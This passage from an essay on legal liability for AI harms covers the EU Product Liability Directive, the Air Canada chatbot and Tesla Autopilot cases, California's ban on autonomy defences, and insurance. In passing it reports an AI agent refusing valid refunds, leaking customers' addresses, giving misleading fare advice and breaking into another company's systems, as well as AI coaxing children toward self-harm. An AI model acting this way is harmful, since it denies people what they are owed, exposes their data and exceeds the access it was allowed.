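If the accident happened in the EU, the pedestrian could seek compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It imposes strict liability and treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still cover older products.

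Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Matthias thought it unfair to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a learning machine does. Under the Directive, the manufacturer must pay without any finding that it is to blame.

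The pedestrian could claim from any of these companies:

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| The robot's maker, or a company that sells the robot as its own | Whenever the robot is defective, even if the fault lies in a component the maker built in |
| The supplier of the model | If the model was a defective component and made the robot defective |
| A company that substantially modified the robot | If the defect relates to the part it modified |
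| The importer or the maker's authorised representative | If the maker is outside the EU |
| A company that stores and ships the robot | If the maker is outside the EU and has neither an importer nor a representative there |
| A distributor | If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |

She can demand the full amount from any company that is liable, and the companies then settle among themselves how much each one pays. None of them can limit its liability to her by contract, and national law can't cap it. Her compensation stays the same even if a hacker exploited a weakness in the robot. The retailer isn't on the list if it only uses the robot, so she would have to base any claim against it on national law.

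Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The volunteers behind OpenClaw would therefore probably owe nothing under the Directive, but a firm that built their code into a robot and sold it would be liable for defects in that code.

The rules on evidence should help her most. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and also require the maker to present technical material in a form people can understand. She still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but the court will presume one or both in some situations:

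- It presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure and she shows that they are likely. The preamble's examples include a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

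The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the preamble, a maker breaks mandatory safety rules if it leaves out the means to keep a legally required log. It can therefore lose a case because it kept no records, although for many AI systems this will matter only when the AI Act's logging duties begin to apply, from December 2027.

The maker's most promising defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The standard is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, regardless of what the maker knew. The relevant period lasts as long as the maker controls the product, and a maker that can still send updates has control. Makers of AI products will presumably argue that nobody can find every fault in a neural network. That argument may succeed for a very rare fault, but it should fail for one that injured people within weeks, because a few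 weeks of realistic testing would probably have revealed it. Member states can abolish the defence for particular kinds of product.

### What the refused customer can claim

The customer with the coffee machine would get nothing under the Directive, even if she lived in Dublin instead of Britain. The Directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It excludes purely financial loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage, such as her €120. It also excludes damage to the defective product itself, so she couldn't claim for the broken machine. If the machine had caught fire, she could have claimed for the damage to her kitchen.

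The forty people whose addresses the agent leaked couldn't claim under the Directive either, because it doesn't cover privacy breaches. Nor could a job applicant whom hiring software rejected because of her ethnicity. They would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

A good reason to exclude financial loss from compensation is that a small mistake could otherwise ruin a company. If faulty software closes a port for a day, for example, thousands of businesses may lose money, and the company would have to compensate them all. But AI agents increasingly handle payments, bookings and claims, where harm is usually financial.

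The Directive doesn't affect claims under contract and consumer law, and the customer has a good claim against the retailer, which sold her a machine that failed after six weeks. British law presumes that a fault that appears within six months was there when she received the goods, unless the retailer proves otherwise. If a repair or replacement doesn't solve the problem, she can return the machine for a refund. She doesn't have to prove anything about the agent, or even know that an agent refused her. This route works only against a business the claimant bought from, so it doesn't help the pedestrian with the broken ankle, who has no contract with anyone.

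### Air Canada's chatbot

A customer can also win a claim about bad advice without having to explain how the software works. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

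British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

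The tribunal never learned how the chatbot had produced its answer, and Air Canada gave no information about how it worked. Rivers could still find negligence, because one part of the website contradicted another and customers had no reason to know which was right. When Air Canada provided no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, he assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and used the figure Moffatt had heard over the telephone.

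He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had waited about 15 months. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a company that documented its defence better might have succeeded. Air Canada had told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the order covered only money and didn't require the update.

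### Tesla's Autopilot

The sums are much larger when someone dies. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

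In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal (2026) gives the awards against the company:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

Total compensation was about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, so Tesla's share is roughly a third. McGee had settled separately.

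The case shows what an alternative design can look like when a computer is partly in control. The claimants argued that the car should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot in places like that junction, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside the lane. A jury can assess these features without learning how the car's software interprets an image.

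The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, joined by an insurers' association and two other business groups, objects that such features were not standard in 2019. Braking for obstacles outside the lane might also have made cars stop for threats that weren't there. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety systems. The Chamber argues that if a company that adds one safety feature becomes liable for leaving out others, it will add none, and it calls the result an "innovation tax". This worry is fair for features that simply make a car safer, but it is less persuasive for checks on the driver's attention, because people tend to stop watching when a system steers well most of the time, as the flight simulations with a faulty aid showed. The jury also assigned most of the responsibility to the driver.

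Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the 11th Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to set the verdict aside, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

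According to Electrek, Tesla told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it, and in October 2025 the judge penalised the company for "willful" violations.

Few such cases reach a jury. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a 2023 crash in California, in which the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died when the car hit a fire engine. The judge had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to continue. The terms of the settlement are confidential. The money may satisfy the family, but the settlement meant Tesla didn't have to explain itself in public.

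### Blaming the machine's autonomy

California has barred an argument close to the one Rivers found in Air Canada's defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, which promoted the law, cited cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm or suicide.

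The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A company can't argue that "the agent did it, not us", but it can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. With a system as unpredictable as a language model, the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm may sound much like the banned one, but it depends on what the company knew and tested. A court can check that against the company's records and ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact sequence of events was not.

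The ban doesn't give a victim a new ground for a claim, so she must still prove negligence, a defect or another ground the law recognises. In Moffatt's case, the ban would have shortened the tribunal's decision by about one paragraph.

### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

People who use their own agents may have to bear the losses by contract, for example if a personal finance agent with a customer's bank login sends €2,000 to the wrong account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses. Hong's *You don't want rogue agents* (2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the same day that it was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. By late November, Citi and Bank of America had also warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's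 mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

The banks have a reasonable case. They didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it, and a customer who gave her password to a friend would also be taking a risk. But the customer using the agent can't inspect it either. The company that supplies it can test and correct it, though its terms probably disclaim liability. Together, the bank's contract and the supplier's may leave the loss with the person least able to prevent it.

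The Product Liability Directive would override a disclaimer like that if the agent had injured her, but it doesn't cover lost money. Consumer law may still strike out an unfair term. Contracts that divide liability between businesses have a similar limit. The lawyers quoted by PYMNTS point out that these contracts don't bind consumers or regulators.

Some banks reduce the possible loss instead. JPMorgan lets customers share their data through approved services that don't need a password. At Scalable Capital, a German bank that lets customers trade through AI assistants, the customer has to approve each trade, and the assistant can't make payments or withdraw money. If the bank could also verify a signed record of what the customer had authorised, like the delegation tokens described earlier, it could tell a mistake by the assistant from an instruction the customer regrets.

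### The dispute over new liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The directive could have helped people claim for financial losses or discrimination where national law allowed such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

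The incidents of 2026 revived the question, and in October it divided the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full set of rules and that her opponents were "screaming for more regulation".

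*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said that the AI Act is enough. But Axel Voss, who like Virkkunen belongs to the centre-right, is among those who see gaps in the law.

The AI Act sets rules for companies and lets authorities fine them, but it doesn't compensate anybody. A better argument against a new law is that the Product Liability Directive is only just beginning to apply, so nobody knows how well it will work. That is a good reason to wait before changing the rules on injuries, but not before addressing financial loss or harm during testing, which the Directive doesn't cover. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it anyway, because only individuals can.

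OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks without help, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc. The proposal would cover harm like the intrusion into Hugging Face and presumably leave out most commercial agents. His support is worth having, but a company facing lawsuits may also prefer a rule it helped write over one a jury might apply.

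In the United States, nobody has yet settled what OpenAI owes for the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive has said that he isn't suing and would like $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September under California's computer-access law. It is seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but not damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit", according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley proposed the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" at the hearing.

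Existing American law may not contain that principle. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) describes a debate over whether to use the federal anti-hacking statute, the powers of the Federal Trade Commission or a new law, and finds no clear answer. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) thinks the courts already have what they need in the doctrine of strict liability for activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people do them. He argues that nobody can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

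Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities seems to suit some uses of AI much better than others. Courts usually reserve it for uncommon activities, such as blasting, and more than a billion people use AI. But very few companies switch off a model's safeguards to test how well it can attack computers, and such testing resembles blasting more closely than running an AI agent that handles refunds does.

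Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a congressional discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill comes close to Hawley's principle and would address the shortage of rules for model developers that Rossini (2026) identifies in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* Opponents can make the Chamber's argument about innovation with more force here, because a developer can't know every use customers will find for its model. Limiting the duty to harms the developer is best placed to prevent would answer part of that objection. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that no liability rule reaches an agent without an identifiable owner.

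### When paying is cheaper than preventing

Even a clear rule may fail to deter a company if few victims make claims under it. Suppose the retailer's agent is about to refuse a valid refund on a €600 fridge, and a €100 check would prevent the mistake. The check is worth making because it costs less than the €600 the customer would lose. If every wronged customer claimed, the retailer would make the check. But if only one in 20 claims, the retailer expects to pay €600 ÷ 20, or €30, so it saves €70 by skipping the check.

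To restore the incentive, a court would have to divide the harm by the chance that the company pays:

| Share of victims who claim | Expected payment if damages are €600 | Damages that would make the company face the full €600 |
|---|---|---|
| All | €600 | €600 |
| 1 in 4 | €150 | €2,400 |
| 1 in 20 | €30 | €12,000 |
| 1 in 100 | €6 | €60,000 |

Courts rarely do this, with good reason. A €12,000 award for a €600 fridge would attract many more claims, including false ones. If half of the victims then claimed, the retailer would expect to pay €6,000 for each mistake, and it would start approving fraudulent requests to be safe. English courts don't award punitive damages for breach of contract. The limit that the three attorneys general want in Florida would allow a total of four times the compensation, or €2,400 for the fridge. With one victim in 20 claiming, the retailer would expect to pay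 €120 for each mistake. That is just enough to justify the €100 check but not a €200 one, even though the €200 check would also be worth making.

By the same formula, the Florida verdict is not obviously excessive. Tesla was ordered to pay about 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be right if the company normally paid for about 18% of the harm it was responsible for. Nobody knows the real percentage, and the jury was punishing Tesla's conduct rather than applying this formula.

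A fine doesn't depend on victims coming forward. The €10,800 a month that the retailer kept from customers who never complained comes to €129,600 a year. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of noticing within the year, the fine would have to exceed €518,400 to make the practice unprofitable. The CMA's maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover would allow such a fine against any large retailer, but the money would go to the state.

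Raising the share of victims who get paid would be better. A regulator could order the retailer to search its log for similar refusals and refund everyone it finds. Ordinary damages would then make the retailer bear nearly the full cost of its mistakes, and no customer would receive a windfall. The search would cost very little.

These sums assume that a company cares only about money and knows the odds. Many managers would voluntarily correct a fault that cheats customers, and bad publicity can cost more than any court would award. But the manager whose budget benefits from the refusals may not be the one who worries about publicity.

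### Companies that cannot pay

Larger damages achieve nothing if the company can't pay them. Suppose a firm with assets of €50 million runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing €500 million of harm. The expected harm is €5 million a year. The firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of €50 million, or €0.5 million a year. It would refuse to spend €1 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk, although this would prevent €5 million a year in expected harm. If the harm occurred, the victims would be left with €450 million in uncompensated losses even if they won every case.

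This problem is likely to grow as small firms gain access to powerful models. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies from special funds, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to create any. Such a fund would help victims, but it would give the firm no reason to buy the precaution unless companies contributed according to their risk.

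### Would compulsory insurance help?

A law could require the firm to insure itself for €500 million before using the agent, so that victims would be sure of payment. The insurer would charge at least the expected loss of €5 million a year. If the insurer reduced the premium by most of that amount for firms that took the €1 million precaution, this firm would take it. Most countries already require drivers to carry insurance for injuries to other people.

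However, the premium has to reflect the firm's precautions. If the insurer charged every firm €5 million regardless of its precautions, an insured firm would have less reason to be careful, because taking precautions would not lower its premium. The insurer therefore needs to inspect the firm's caps, logs and stop drills, much as an auditor would, and to know how much each of them reduces losses.

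Insurers have been wary of covering liability for AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broad exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. Some specialists do sell cover for losses caused by AI tools, but a company's ordinary liability policy could exclude the claim it is most likely to face. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a leading developer's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Insurers find it hard to price a risk when they don't know who will be liable for it.

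Insurers also lack data. They can estimate the cost of car accidents because they have records of millions of them. Suppose an insurer has watched 100 firms use similar AI agents for a year and seen no major loss. Each firm's true chance of a major loss could still be anywhere from zero to about 3% a year, so the fair annual premium for €500 million of cover could be anything from nothing to €15 million. By the time the insurer has watched for several years, the firms will be using different models. Confidential settlements like Tesla's also prevent insurers from learning what accidents cost.

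Shared models also make AI risks harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for €1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €10 million, and the total won't vary much. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault would affect every one of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average is still €10 million a year, but the insurer has to be able to find €1 billion at once.

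If governments made insurance compulsory now, insurers would in effect decide who could use AI agents. Some would refuse to insure them, and others might sell policies with so many exclusions that they satisfied the law without covering much. Compulsory insurance makes most sense for machines like the delivery robot, whose accidents resemble those insurers already understand. The retailer using the refund agent hardly needs it, since a business that handles €1.2 million of refund requests a month can pay for €12,000 of wrongful refusals itself.

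For rare and very large harms, a government could copy the American insurance scheme for nuclear power. Each operator buys as much private insurance as the market will provide, and after a serious accident all of them must contribute to a common fund. AI developers would then have a financial reason to care about their competitors' safety, and insurers would not have to guess the odds of a catastrophe. The nuclear scheme also limits the industry's total liability, so victims of a big enough accident would still depend on the government for compensation above that limit.

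Incident-reporting duties could supply the missing data if insurers received reports of near misses with the companies' names removed. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't require anyone to buy insurance. It only requires the Commission to report, by December 2030, on whether insurance is available.
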